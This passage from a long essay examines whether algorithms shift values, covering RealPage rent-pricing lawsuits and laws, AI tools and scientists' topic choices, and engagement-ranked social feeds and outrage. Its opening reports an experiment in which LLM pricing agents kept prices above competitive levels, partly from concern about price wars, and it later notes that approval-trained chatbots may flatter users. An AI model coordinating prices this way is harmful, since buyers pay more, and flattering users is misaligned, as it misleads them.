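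Prices were above the competitive level under both sets of instructions, but they were much higher when the instructions warned against doing anything to undermine profitability than when they pointed out that undercutting a rival usually increases sales. A manager could easily write the profitability warning without thinking of rivals. The agents' notes contained concerns about starting a price war, and further tests suggested that these concerns contributed to the high prices. The experiment used a simple market and a model that has long been superseded, so it shows that pricing agents can behave this way but not how often they do in real markets.

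Neither study involves a change in anyone's values. The German station owners may have believed throughout that rivals should price independently, and as far as the data show, they did price independently. If prices can rise while everyone keeps to the norm, price data cannot show whether the norm has weakened.

### The lawsuits and the new laws

The federal case against RealPage ended without a finding on whether the company broke the law. The government sued in August 2024 and filed a proposed settlement in November 2025, which a North Carolina judge approved in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage admitted no wrongdoing, according to WSOC-TV. Under the main terms listed in National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, RealPage may no longer use competitors' private data when it calculates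 rents. It may train its models on such data only if they are at least 12 months old, and it must remove or redesign features that limited price cuts. The law firm Taft told landlords in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* that they could carry on "mostly with business as usual".

The Justice Department has dealt with the landlords separately. A court entered a final judgment against Greystar, one of the largest, in March 2026. The department filed its *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) for Willow Bridge in July and another for Pinnacle on 4 September. According to Mondaq's *DOJ Signals Increased Antitrust Scrutiny of Algorithmic Pricing in Willow Bridge Decision*, the department holds that landlords can break the law by adopting a shared tool, even without a secret deal or any direct contact. The Third Circuit recently revived claims against Atlantic City casino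 hotels, deepening a split with the Ninth Circuit over liability for shared pricing algorithms.

In October 2026 a judge refused to dismiss nine states' claims against RealPage, according to the Oregon Attorney General's *Court Sides with Attorney General Rayfield, Allows RealPage Rent-Pricing Case to Move* (2026). A federal judge has also allowed New Jersey's separate case to proceed against RealPage and most of the landlords. Renters have won about $360 million in settlements from 41 property companies, and a Tennessee judge gave final approval on 15 October 2026. Realtid's *Hyresvärdar betalar 3,3 miljarder efter misstänkt algoritmkartell* reports that the companies deny breaking the law and that the renters' case against RealPage continues.

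Four states now have laws on algorithmic pricing. California amended its antitrust law in October 2025 to forbid using a common pricing algorithm in a conspiracy to restrain trade, and New York and Connecticut also passed laws, according to Mondaq's *2025 Antitrust Round-Up*. New Jersey followed in July 2026 with an act that takes effect on 1 July 2027. Landlords there may still use algorithms, but may not pay for a system that collects private information from two or more owners and uses it to recommend rents or occupancy levels, according to National Law Review's *New Jersey Enacts Laws Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and Consumer Cost Protections*. Hoboken and Jersey City already had bans, and San Francisco, Philadelphia and Minneapolis have also acted against such software. Terziev and Gulker (2026) object in *Rent-setting algorithms require targeted regulation, not new laws* that vague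 laws that differ from place to place leave companies unsure what they may do.

RealPage has said publicly that landlords always make the final decision, that its software recommends cuts as well as increases, and that rents are high because there are too few homes. The acceptance rate partly supports the first claim, and the price cuts that Calder-Wang and Kim found during busts support the second. The third claim and the accusation could both be true, because a shortage of homes and coordinated pricing can both raise rents. The defence is weakest on the built-in rules. If the complaint describes them correctly, a landlord who rejected every recommendation could still have charged rents that reflected competitors' private data.

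### Did landlords' view of acceptable conduct change?

Higher rents are an ordinary economic harm. If a landlord always wanted to charge more and bought a tool that made it possible, the landlord's values have not changed. Values would be distorted only if people in the business came to accept conduct they would otherwise have thought improper, or to care less about keeping homes occupied.

Some documents in the complaint suggest a relaxed attitude to the first norm. A RealPage vice-president said there was "greater good in everybody succeeding" than in landlords competing in a way that held the industry back. Representatives of fifteen landlords met online as YieldStar users in May 2021 and, within about 15 minutes, told one another what they planned for renewal increases and discounts. One of them asked, with a smiley, whether they were "deciding as a group to remove hesitation". When a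 property manager in Minnesota held back because of price-fixing laws, a manager at a rival firm treated the objection as something new and offered to keep sharing.

But these people may never have felt bound by the norm, and there is good evidence that the practice is older than the software. Managers had long telephoned competitors every week to ask about rents and vacancies. A senior director at the property firm Cushman & Wakefield said in 2023 that this had been "prevalent in our industry for a long time". Many people in the business may therefore have already treated rivals as colleagues, and if so, RealPage automated an existing habit.

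Others clearly knew the norm. A prospective client praised AIRM for using other subscribers' private data and in the same message called this "classic price fixing". In 2018, RealPage explained in training material for a different product that it couldn't automatically update competitors' rents for clients, because that might count as illegal collusion. After press reports in late 2022, RealPage began warning users not to discuss prices at its meetings, and some landlords later banned calls to competitors. These steps look more like a response to legal danger than a change of heart. Like Nguyen's law school administrators, landlords may just have followed an incentive, and the complaint doesn't establish that their values changed.

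Landlords who used RealPage's advisory service agreed to judge the software by revenue growth instead of occupancy, and to change leasing agents' commissions to match. This replaced a broader view of how well a building was doing with a number chosen by the supplier, which resembles the start of value capture. Yet some clients resisted. One complained in June 2023 that something in the model was "broken", because it was not cutting rents much even though many flats were available in the busy summer season. RealPage replied that the model predicted more revenue from letting fewer flats at higher prices. This client evidently still wanted a full building. Where landlords gave in, occupancy lost value weight in their decisions, much as need did at the invented housing office, though there is no sign that they came to care less about it.

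It is also doubtful that most landlords valued occupancy for its own sake. If they filled flats only because full buildings usually earned more, the software corrected their rule of thumb for making money without changing their aims. The same correction would be a loss for a housing association or a city, which may want homes occupied for the sake of the people in them.

The definition of a value distortion is also hard to apply here because landlords chose this process. They bought the software and, according to the complaint, understood that it used their competitors' data. Renters did not choose it and bear the cost, but nobody claims that it changed their values. Property managers come closest to fitting the definition. Many worked under a system their employers had selected, and had to defend each recommendation they rejected to an outside adviser and sometimes to their own boss. If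 they came to expect everyone in the trade to follow the recommendations, a new social norm would have formed among them. The complaint documents the pressure on these managers, but not what they came to believe.

No published survey appears to have compared what landlords or property managers consider acceptable between competitors before and after they adopted the software, or compared the views of users with those of firms that never used it. The available testimony comes from documents that prosecutors selected to prove an agreement, and because the federal case settled, no defence lawyer has cross-examined the witnesses at trial. The remaining cases may produce more evidence, but a court can find that landlords coordinated their rents without deciding whether any of them had changed their views of right and wrong.

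## AI tools and what scientists choose to study

Most academic scientists choose their own topics, which gives them more freedom than a property manager using RealPage has. So a research community's values show in what its members study, which papers they cite, and whom universities and funders reward. These signs are imperfect, because a scientist may neglect a question she considers important if nobody will fund it or no known method could answer it.

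Even before AI tools spread, the work that earned scientists rewards differed from the work they valued. In *AI won’t fix a broken system*, the neuroscientist and journalist Tim Requarth (2026) complains that universities push researchers towards safe projects by judging them on what is easy to count, such as papers, grants and citations. He cites a 2015 Pew survey in which 69% of scientists in the American Association for the Advancement of Science said the focus on quick results had too much influence on the direction of research. A review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026), adds that the indicators easiest to count in academic evaluation are the ones that rise when scientists adopt AI.

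### How a tool can redirect research

In a preprint on protein research, Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, model the choice of topic. A researcher can pursue only one project, and picks the one with the highest expected payoff:

expected payoff = chance of success × value of the discovery − cost

Suppose a geologist is choosing between two questions that cost the same to study. She has plentiful satellite data on one but only a few rock samples for the other. She values an answer to the satellite question at 2 and an answer to the rock question at 3, and puts her chances of success at 50% and 40%. Before costs, the expected payoffs are 1.0 and 1.2, so she chooses the rock question. Then an AI tool raises her chances to 80% and 44%. The expected payoffs are now 1.6 and 1.32, so she switches to the satellite question, even though she still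 thinks the rock question matters more. If her colleagues reason the same way, the field will shift towards questions with satellite data, even though none of them has decided that the rock questions matter less.

The direction of the drift depends on where the tool helps most. The geologist's tool multiplied her chance of success by 1.6 for the satellite question but only by 1.1 for the rock question. Sun and colleagues call such a tool "data-reinforcing", and they call a tool "frontier-expanding" if it raises the chance of success most where existing evidence is thinnest.

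### AI papers and scientific careers

The largest study of this drift is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026). Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics, where researchers develop AI methods, to study what happens when other sciences use those methods.

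To find the papers that used AI, they trained a language model called BERT on the titles and abstracts of papers from AI journals and conferences and of other papers. They then had experts label 1,320 papers without seeing the model's answers, with three experts judging each paper. The model achieved an average F1 score of 0.875 against the experts' majority verdicts. This score combines precision, the share of flagged papers that really used AI, with recall, the share of real AI papers that the model flagged:

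F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model with 90% precision and 85% recall, for example, would score about 0.87. The researchers' model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. At that rate, a simple random sample of 1,320 would contain about ten AI papers. If the researchers tested the model on a sample with a higher share of AI papers, the score may overstate its performance on the full collection.

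In this study, "AI" mostly refers to tools other than chatbots. The most common methods included support vector machines and principal component analysis, which are statistical techniques much older than LLMs, and the neural networks used for images. LLMs appear only in the last few years of the data. The model also misses any use of AI that the title and abstract don't reveal, so a chemist who used ChatGPT to edit her paper without mentioning it in either would count as a non-user.

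Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI led their first project after an average of 7.33 years, compared with 8.70 years for others. Hao and colleagues counted a paper's last-named author as the project's leader, as is usual in these fields. Teams on AI papers were smaller, mainly because they included fewer junior scientists.

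### How the study measured breadth and engagement

To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues used a model that turns each paper's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers. These numbers act as coordinates, so papers on similar subjects lie close together. In each discipline, the researchers drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers at random, found the average position (the centre) of each batch, and measured how far the most distant paper lay from it:

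knowledge extent = largest distance from any paper in the batch to the batch's centre

They repeated this 1,000 times. The median knowledge extent of the AI batches was 4.63% smaller, and AI papers had a smaller extent in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields. Knowledge extent depends on the single most distant paper, so one outlier can change it a great deal. However, AI papers also had lower entropy, a measure of how evenly papers spread across subjects, so a few outliers are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

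The study's abstract reports that AI adoption shrinks the volume of topics studied by 4.63%. This figure is a difference between AI papers and other papers, measured as a distance and not as a number of topics, so it doesn't mean that science lost about a twentieth of its subjects. AI papers were too small a share of the total to have narrowed science by nearly that much, although their share is growing quickly. Some of the difference may also come from vocabulary, since abstracts that all mention neural networks could lie closer together even if one concerns skin cancer and another asteroids.

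Engagement measures how often papers that cite the same work also cite each other. If ten later papers cite an original paper, they form 45 possible pairs. If nine of those pairs are linked by a citation, engagement is 9/45, or 20%. Engagement was 22% lower around AI papers, which in this example would leave about seven linked pairs instead of nine. Hao and colleagues describe the result as "lonely crowds", in which many people work around a popular paper without responding to each other. They also found that, among papers citing the same work, the closest pairs without a citation between them were much more alike than the closest pairs with one, which suggests that some scientists were duplicating each other's work without knowing it.

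A more innocent explanation for part of this result is that papers citing a given AI paper covered a 3.46% wider range of subjects than papers citing other work. A heart specialist and a geologist who both borrow a method from the same AI paper have no particular reason to cite one another.

Hao and colleagues also examined why scientists adopted AI more in some areas than in others. The availability of data made a difference, while a topic's inherent popularity, earlier impact and priority for funders made almost none. The geologist's choice fits this finding well.

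### Large language models and polished writing

The evidence on LLMs specifically is different. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the full texts of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The range of topics in physics and mathematics hardly changed. It narrowed in computer science, but the decline began long before ChatGPT and may have slowed since 2021. Biomedical papers seemed to grow more alike after 2022, but most of the apparent loss of diversity disappeared when the researchers removed 105 stock phrases about matters such as licensing and authors' contributions, which journals had added as they standardised their formats. Another descriptive study, *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026), found that papers in major fields became more evenly spread across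 about 3,000 topics after 2022.

LLMs have had a clearer effect on how much scientists write and on what good writing reveals about their work. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from three archives, covering January 2018 to June 2024. The researchers had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and used the differences in wording to detect probable LLM use in later ones. After an author's first detected use, their output rose 36% to 60% relative to similar authors, depending on the archive. The gains tended to be largest for researchers with Asian names working in Asia, which suggests that LLMs reduce the disadvantage of writing in a second language.

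Kusumegi and colleagues then scored each text's complexity by the length of its sentences and words, and checked which preprints later appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Complex prose was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers written without an LLM, but a lower chance among papers written with one. They found the same reversal in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference, so the result doesn't depend only on which preprints had time to reach a journal.

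Complex prose used to be a rough sign that authors had taken care over their work. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors and referees who stop trusting it may rely more on an author's reputation and institution. This would give status more weight relative to merit in their decisions, even if they value good research as much as before. Kusumegi and colleagues don't show that this has happened.

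They also found that LLM users cited a wider range of work. Their references were slightly more recent and less famous, and 11.9% more likely to be books. Scientists can read and cite more widely while still choosing to study a narrower range of topics.

### AlphaFold and neglected proteins

The best evidence that AI can draw attention to neglected subjects comes from protein research. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, which helps explain what the protein does in a cell. Finding one shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the molecules in the chain. In July 2021 DeepMind published about 365,000 predictions, including shapes for almost all human proteins, and released more than 200 million a year later.

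Hill and Stein (2026) used this release as a natural experiment in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. A predicted structure helped scientists a lot if the protein's structure was unsolved, but little if it was already known. Hill and Stein followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024 and counted the papers about each one, excluding papers whose purpose was to determine a structure. Before the release, research on solved and unsolved proteins grew at similar rates. Afterwards, research on unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to research on solved ones, depending on how they counted papers about several proteins. By 2024 the difference had reached 35% to 40%.

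One such paper came from a laboratory studying how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. The team used AlphaFold's predicted structure of Tmem81, a protein nobody had connected with reproduction, to work out that it might form a complex with two other sperm proteins. Experiments then supported the idea.

The increase is smaller, at 7% to 17%, if proteins count as solved whenever scientists already knew the structure of a roughly similar protein. It also started from a low base, since solved proteins had previously attracted at least nine times as many papers each. If a solved protein gets ten papers and an unsolved one gets one, a 40% rise brings the unsolved protein to only 1.4. Hill and Stein found no sign that early drug research had shifted towards unsolved proteins, though that estimate is imprecise. They suggest that drug researchers first need to know what a protein does and how it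 contributes to disease.

Sun and colleagues found a related change among scientists who determine protein structures by experiment. The share of these scientists' work devoted to new kinds of protein had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it stopped falling after AlphaFold2's release. The change occurred mainly for proteins with high-confidence AlphaFold2 predictions, and in papers that cited AlphaFold. A general recovery of laboratory work after the Covid-19 pandemic would not easily produce this pattern, although Sun and colleagues cannot rule out that it contributed.

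### How both results can hold

AlphaFold2 supplied information about proteins for which scientists had no structures. Many of the tools in Hao and colleagues' data find patterns in data that scientists already have, so they are of little use where data are scarce. In Sun and colleagues' terms, AlphaFold2 is a frontier-expanding tool, while the average AI tool in Hao and colleagues' data may be data-reinforcing.

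The tool's capability may also affect what scientists choose to study. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises a model by the economist Joshua Gans in which AI fills gaps between known facts. A moderately capable tool makes it easier to work within well-understood areas, so scientists do more incremental research. Only a highly capable tool makes more novel research worth the risk. On this view, results from decades of weaker tools may be a poor guide to how current AI will affect research.

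The studies also make different comparisons. Hill and Stein compared proteins with other proteins, so they would not have detected whether AlphaFold drew scientists into protein research from subjects with much less data. AlphaFold2 depended on structures that biologists had collected over five decades, and few other fields have similar data. AI could therefore broaden research within a well-documented field while concentrating science as a whole on such fields.

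Also, only about 2% of the protein papers in 2024 cited any of the three main AlphaFold papers, so Hao and colleagues' classifier would probably have counted most of them as non-AI research. If AlphaFold encouraged their authors to study more varied proteins, it would have broadened the comparison group and made AI papers look narrower.

### Who adopts AI first

Ambitious scientists may adopt new tools sooner, and they would probably have published more anyway. When Hao and colleagues compared scientists who had been in similar positions early in their careers, AI users still had advantages. But scientists with similar early records can differ in ambition, funding or help, and Hao and colleagues accept that they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

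How researchers identify adopters can add to the problem. In their analysis of careers, Hao and colleagues counted anyone who had published an AI paper as an AI scientist. Suppose every paper had the same 0.75% chance of using AI. A scientist with ten papers would have about a 7% chance of counting as an AI scientist, and one with a hundred papers about 53%. Prolific scientists would be overrepresented among AI users even if AI did not help them. Kusumegi and colleagues face a similar difficulty because they can only date an author's adoption by a paper the author wrote. Adoption is more likely to be detected when an author is writing more papers, so the increase in output can look like a result of adoption.

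The finding about topics may also reflect selection. If scientists took up AI mostly in areas that were already crowded, AI papers would cover a narrower range of topics even if AI had not changed what scientists study. To measure AI's effect, we would need to know what the same scientists would have studied without it, and comparing AI papers with other papers does not show this. Hill and Stein come closer because they use research on proteins with already solved structures to estimate how research on unsolved ones might have grown without the predictions.

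### Changed values or changed costs

None of these studies measured what scientists consider important. Data availability better explained where scientists adopted AI than funders' priorities did, which suggests that they were responding to what had become easier. The AlphaFold results support the same reading, because more papers on neglected proteins appeared within about three years once predictions made those proteins easier to study. Some scientists had apparently already been interested in these proteins but had found them too expensive or too risky to pursue.

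Scientists' values would have changed if they came to think a question mattered less because AI could not help with it. *When AI Meets Science* (2026) raises a related worry, that scholars may choose topics for the chance to use AI and gain visibility rather than for their relevance. As with Nguyen's law schools, counts of papers and citations cannot show whether these scholars are responding to an incentive or have come to believe that the most visible topics are the most important, which would be value capture.

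A community's values could also shift without anyone changing their mind. In Hao and colleagues' data, junior scientists who used AI had a 45% chance of going on to lead projects, 13.64% higher than others, although the statistical support for this difference is weak in several disciplines. If using AI does improve scientists' prospects, and if those drawn to data-rich questions are more likely to use it, they will gradually make up more of the senior scientists who referee papers and appoint staff. Scientists who care most about questions with little data would become rarer.

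It is uncertain whether scientists would object to this. Hao and colleagues accept that concentrated attention can help people check results and find practical solutions sooner, and a patient waiting for a treatment might prefer it. They worry more about questions on the origins of natural phenomena, where data are necessarily scarce. Scientists choose their tools individually, without anyone deciding how those choices together affect which questions a field pursues, and no one appears to have surveyed scientists on whether they would endorse the combined effect.

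## Ranked feeds and the tone of political speech

A politician who posts on Facebook sees likes and comments within minutes. How many she gets depends partly on how many people see the post, which the platform's software decides by predicting how users will react. Critics allege that this has made political speech angrier and led parties and voters to care less about civility and honest argument.

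The allegation combines two effects. Ranking may change the attitudes of people who read the feed, for example by making them more hostile to the other party. It may also change what parties, publishers and ordinary users write, because they can see which posts do well. Either could happen without the other. Politicians might keep posting attacks because they get shared, even if reading them doesn't change anyone's opinion. Politicians have complained mostly about the effect on writers, but most experiments have tested the effect on readers.

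### How a feed ranks posts by predicted engagement

A chronological feed shows the newest posts first, usually from accounts the user follows. An engagement-ranked feed puts the posts that the user is most likely to react to at the top. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, describe the system that Twitter, now called X, used in April 2023. It predicted ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet, retweeting it, or lingering on it for at least two minutes. In its simplest form, such a system gives each kind of reaction a number of points and calculates:

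score = sum of (predicted chance of each reaction × points for that reaction)

The points matter a great deal. Facebook's come from Hagey and Horwitz (2021), in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* report on internal company documents. From 2018, Facebook counted a like as one point, an emoji reaction as five and a significant comment as 30. Suppose a party writes two posts about a hospital closure. One lists which wards will close and when, and the other calls the health minister a liar. The system makes these predictions for one user:

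| | Informative post | Angry post |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like (1 point) | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of an emoji reaction (5 points) | 2% | 6% |
| Chance of a significant comment (30 points) | 1% | 4% |
| Score | 0.60 | 1.55 |

The angry post ranks higher. If every reaction counted for one point, the informative post would score higher, at 0.23 to 0.15. The system can rank the angry post first without detecting anger, and a comment raises the score whether its author agrees with the post or is furious about it.

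Facebook later reduced the value of the angry emoji gradually, from five points to zero by October 2020, according to The Washington Post (2021). In the example, the angry post's score would fall only to 1.25 even if all its emoji reactions were angry ones, because most of its points come from comments.

### Facebook's 2018 change

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively watching videos and reading articles was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. According to internal documents, Facebook also made the change because likes, comments and reshares had declined throughout 2017. Hagey and Horwitz report that the new formula slowed the fall in comments, and that users found posts from people close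 to them more meaningful. But Facebook's data scientists also concluded that the formula's heavy weighting of reshared material amplified angry voices.

Publishers noticed quickly. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, told Facebook that the formula was rewarding the most divisive things his company produced. His example, a list of things that almost all white people are supposedly guilty of saying, drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people who criticised BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued with each other about race. Articles about animals and self-care had trouble finding an audience. Peretti was not a neutral witness, because BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for traffic, but the posts he complained about had done well.

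Political parties made similar complaints to Facebook researchers who visited the European Union and reported back in April 2019. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from an even split of positive and negative to 80% negative, and said the new formula was the reason. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". According to the documents, some European parties had even changed their policy positions to do better on the platform.

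Facebook's staff proposed several remedies. In spring 2020 the company removed the boost it gave to posts about civic matters and health that long chains of users were likely to reshare. Zuckerberg was open to testing this change more widely, but not to launching it if it materially reduced interactions. In 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely someone was to comment on or share political content.

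Independent evidence supports only part of the parties' accounts in the Facebook documents. Dominik Batorski, a founder of the Polish analytics firm Sotrender, examined parties' public posts for The Washington Post. He found that negative posts were more likely to be widely shared after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before then. But the opposition party Civic Platform had already turned more negative in 2015, when it lost elections, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. His analysis covered only official pages, and he noted that much of the parties' fighting took place elsewhere. He also could not check the 80% estimate directly, because Facebook's report did not name the party.

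Data from other countries do not settle the question. In Spain, insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics rose by 43% in the 15 months after clashes over Catalan separatism in autumn 2017, but the clashes could explain this. Bene (2021), in *Engaging Users*, analysed 9,703 Facebook posts by 68 parties in twelve countries, but all the posts date from the 2019 European election campaign, so they cannot show how parties wrote before the change. In the United States, Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* reports that the total shares of local Republican parties' posts had doubled relative to those of local Democratic parties by the first half of 2019. The researchers thought the new formula might be responsible but could not be sure, and shares measure a post's success rather than its tone. Overall, the evidence that the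 rewards for negative posts changed is stronger than the evidence that parties in general became more negative.

If the Polish and Spanish parties described their own conduct accurately, civility lost value weight in their decisions about what to post. They did not choose the formula, and many of those that had turned negative told Facebook they worried about the long-term effects on democracy. Their case fits the definition of a value distortion better than the case of RealPage's landlords, who bought their software and profited from it. It is not value capture, because politicians who regret their attacks have not mistaken shares for good politics. Not every party objected. The far-right Confederation, which won 7% of the vote a year after it was founded, attributed about 70% of that success to Facebook. The head of its social media team called the formula a "hate algorithm" and said his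 party was good with emotional messages.

### How likes and shares teach outrage

Parties employ staff to study what works, but ordinary users may learn the same lesson without trying. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues tested this on Twitter in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*. They defined moral outrage as feelings such as anger or disgust at a perceived moral violation, combined with blame or a wish to punish. They trained a classifier on 26,000 labelled tweets and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half of these users had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation hearings for the US Supreme Court in 2018. The rest, who were less politically engaged, had tweeted about a passenger whom United Airlines forcibly removed from an overbooked plane.

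When a user's outraged tweets received twice the usual number of likes and shares, the user posted 2% to 3% more outraged tweets the next day they tweeted. The estimate accounts for how much the person tweeted and for likes and shares on other tweets. The association was weaker among people who had used Twitter for longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked.

People also expressed more outrage if their contacts held more extreme political views, whatever their own views were. They may have been following their network's norms, or outraged people may choose contacts with extreme views. To separate these explanations, Brady and colleagues ran two experiments on a simulated version of Twitter, with 120 people in each. Participants first scrolled through 12 tweets from their supposed new network. For some, nine of the 12 tweets expressed outrage, and for the others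 none did. All participants then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, and saw how many likes each choice earned.

Participants' first choices, made before they had received any likes, tended to match the tweets they had just read. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and both groups chose them more often as the trials went on. In the second experiment, tweets typical of a participant's network earned more likes, so participants in neutral networks learned to post more neutral tweets.

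These experiments do not show that anyone came to think outrage was right. The researchers gave participants an incentive to collect likes, so it made sense to choose outraged tweets. Brady and colleagues also stress that they measured the expression of outrage, not the feeling. They did not vary how the feed was ranked, but they infer that ranking matters because it determines how many people see a post and so how many can like it.

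Learned outrage could still change a norm, since norms depend on what people expect of each other. For *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, Brady, Luo and colleagues asked Twitter users how outraged they had been when they wrote a tweet, and asked other people to judge how outraged the writers had been. The observers consistently overestimated the writers' outrage, and the researchers argue that such errors lead people to overestimate hostility between groups. If users write more angrily than they feel and readers believe the anger is real, both may come to expect a harsher style of argument than most of them would choose.

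### What Twitter's ranking promoted

People can learn outrage from likes through the feed only if the ranking gives outraged posts an advantage. Milli and colleagues tested this in February 2023 with 806 American Twitter users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each user's ranked feed, and the researchers compared them with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants saw both sets mixed together and rated the emotions each tweet's author expressed and the emotions they felt while reading it. They also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it and, if the tweet was political, how it made them feel about each side.

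The researchers reported the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Tweets in the ranked feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They also contained more hostility towards the other political side (0.24), and made readers feel worse about that side (0.17).

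Users did not want this selection of political tweets. They rated the ranked feed 0.06 standard deviations higher overall than the chronological feed, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so their behaviour favoured a feed whose political content they liked less. This is some evidence that users would not endorse the ranking, although not wanting a tweet is different from objecting to a change in one's values.

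Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed made of the ten tweets each user most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common. The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to draw on, half of them already selected for engagement, so a platform with millions of posts might do better. Still, a feed based on what people say they want could flatter them, which is also a problem for chatbots trained on users' approval.

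### Experiments on readers' attitudes

Milli and colleagues recorded reactions to single tweets, and such reactions may fade within minutes. To find out whether ranking changes readers more generally, researchers have to change people's feeds for a while and then question those people. Most such studies have measured affective polarization, or hostility towards the opposing party. They often use a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their feelings towards that party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

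The largest such experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, in cooperation with their owner, now Meta. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for some consenting users for three months, with more than 20,000 participants on each platform. With the chronological feed, users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less uncivil content on Facebook. They also spent much less time there. Yet their affective polarization, issue polarization and political knowledge did not change significantly. The experiment was large enough to detect an average change in affective polarization of about 0.03 standard deviations, which would be less than one degree if thermometer ratings had a standard deviation of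 25 degrees.

Another Meta experiment removed reshared posts, which Facebook's own data scientists had blamed for spreading anger. According to Scimex, a science news service, this cut political news in people's feeds by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 30.6%. Participants learned less about the news, but their polarization did not change significantly. A third experiment, which reduced content from like-minded sources, had no detectable effect on polarization either.

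A more targeted change did have an effect. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues moved only hostile political posts. An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the experiment, which involved 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X and took place during the 2024 presidential campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that sent their feed to an LLM as it loaded. The LLM checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four counted as hostile.

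After three days without any change, the extension reranked some participants' feeds for a week. One experiment moved hostile posts far down the feed, which reduced exposure to them by 91% compared with a control group. A separate experiment added about 11 hostile posts a day on average, which raised exposure by 23%. The day after the reranking ended, participants shown fewer hostile posts rated the other party's supporters 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group did, and those shown more rated them 2.48 degrees colder. Both 95% confidence intervals came close to zero, so the true effects could be very small or about twice the estimates. Participants' anger and sadness also changed while they were using the feed, but not in the survey afterwards.

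Piccardi and colleagues estimate that each effect equals roughly three years' growth in American affective polarization. That is a striking change for one week, though they did not test whether it lasted. They also found that political posts attracted more engagement than non-political ones, but hostile political posts attracted no more than other political posts. Feeds ranked by engagement may therefore promote hostility mainly because they promote political posts, at least for users like these participants.

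*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on the ranking that X itself used in summer 2023. The researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. At the start, 76% were using the ranked feed, X's default, so the researchers could measure the effects of both turning ranking on and turning it off.

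Turning the ranked feed off did not significantly change people's political attitudes, much as in the Meta experiments, but turning it on moved opinions in a conservative direction. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Affective polarization and party identification did not change in either direction.

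Gauthier and colleagues suggest that turning ranking on and turning it off have different effects because of the accounts people follow. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would also appear in a chronological feed. Someone who had used the ranked feed for years would therefore keep seeing such posts after leaving it. This could help explain the null results at Meta, where participants started from a ranked feed. But the findings about turning ranking on come from about 1,200 people who had previously chosen the chronological feed and who may have differed from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.

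The change in policy priorities is the result closest to a change in how much weight people give their values. It may still reflect what people had recently read about, since someone who sees more posts about crime could rank crime higher without caring more about order or less about liberty. Warmth towards the other party's supporters is a feeling, and a person can dislike her opponents and still believe she owes them civility.

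### What individual experiments leave open

Milli and colleagues point out that the chronological-feed experiment at Meta could not capture any effect of ranking on what users produce. When researchers give a few thousand users a chronological feed, everybody else keeps the ranked one. Parties and newspapers write for the whole platform, so they have the same reasons as before to seek comments and shares.

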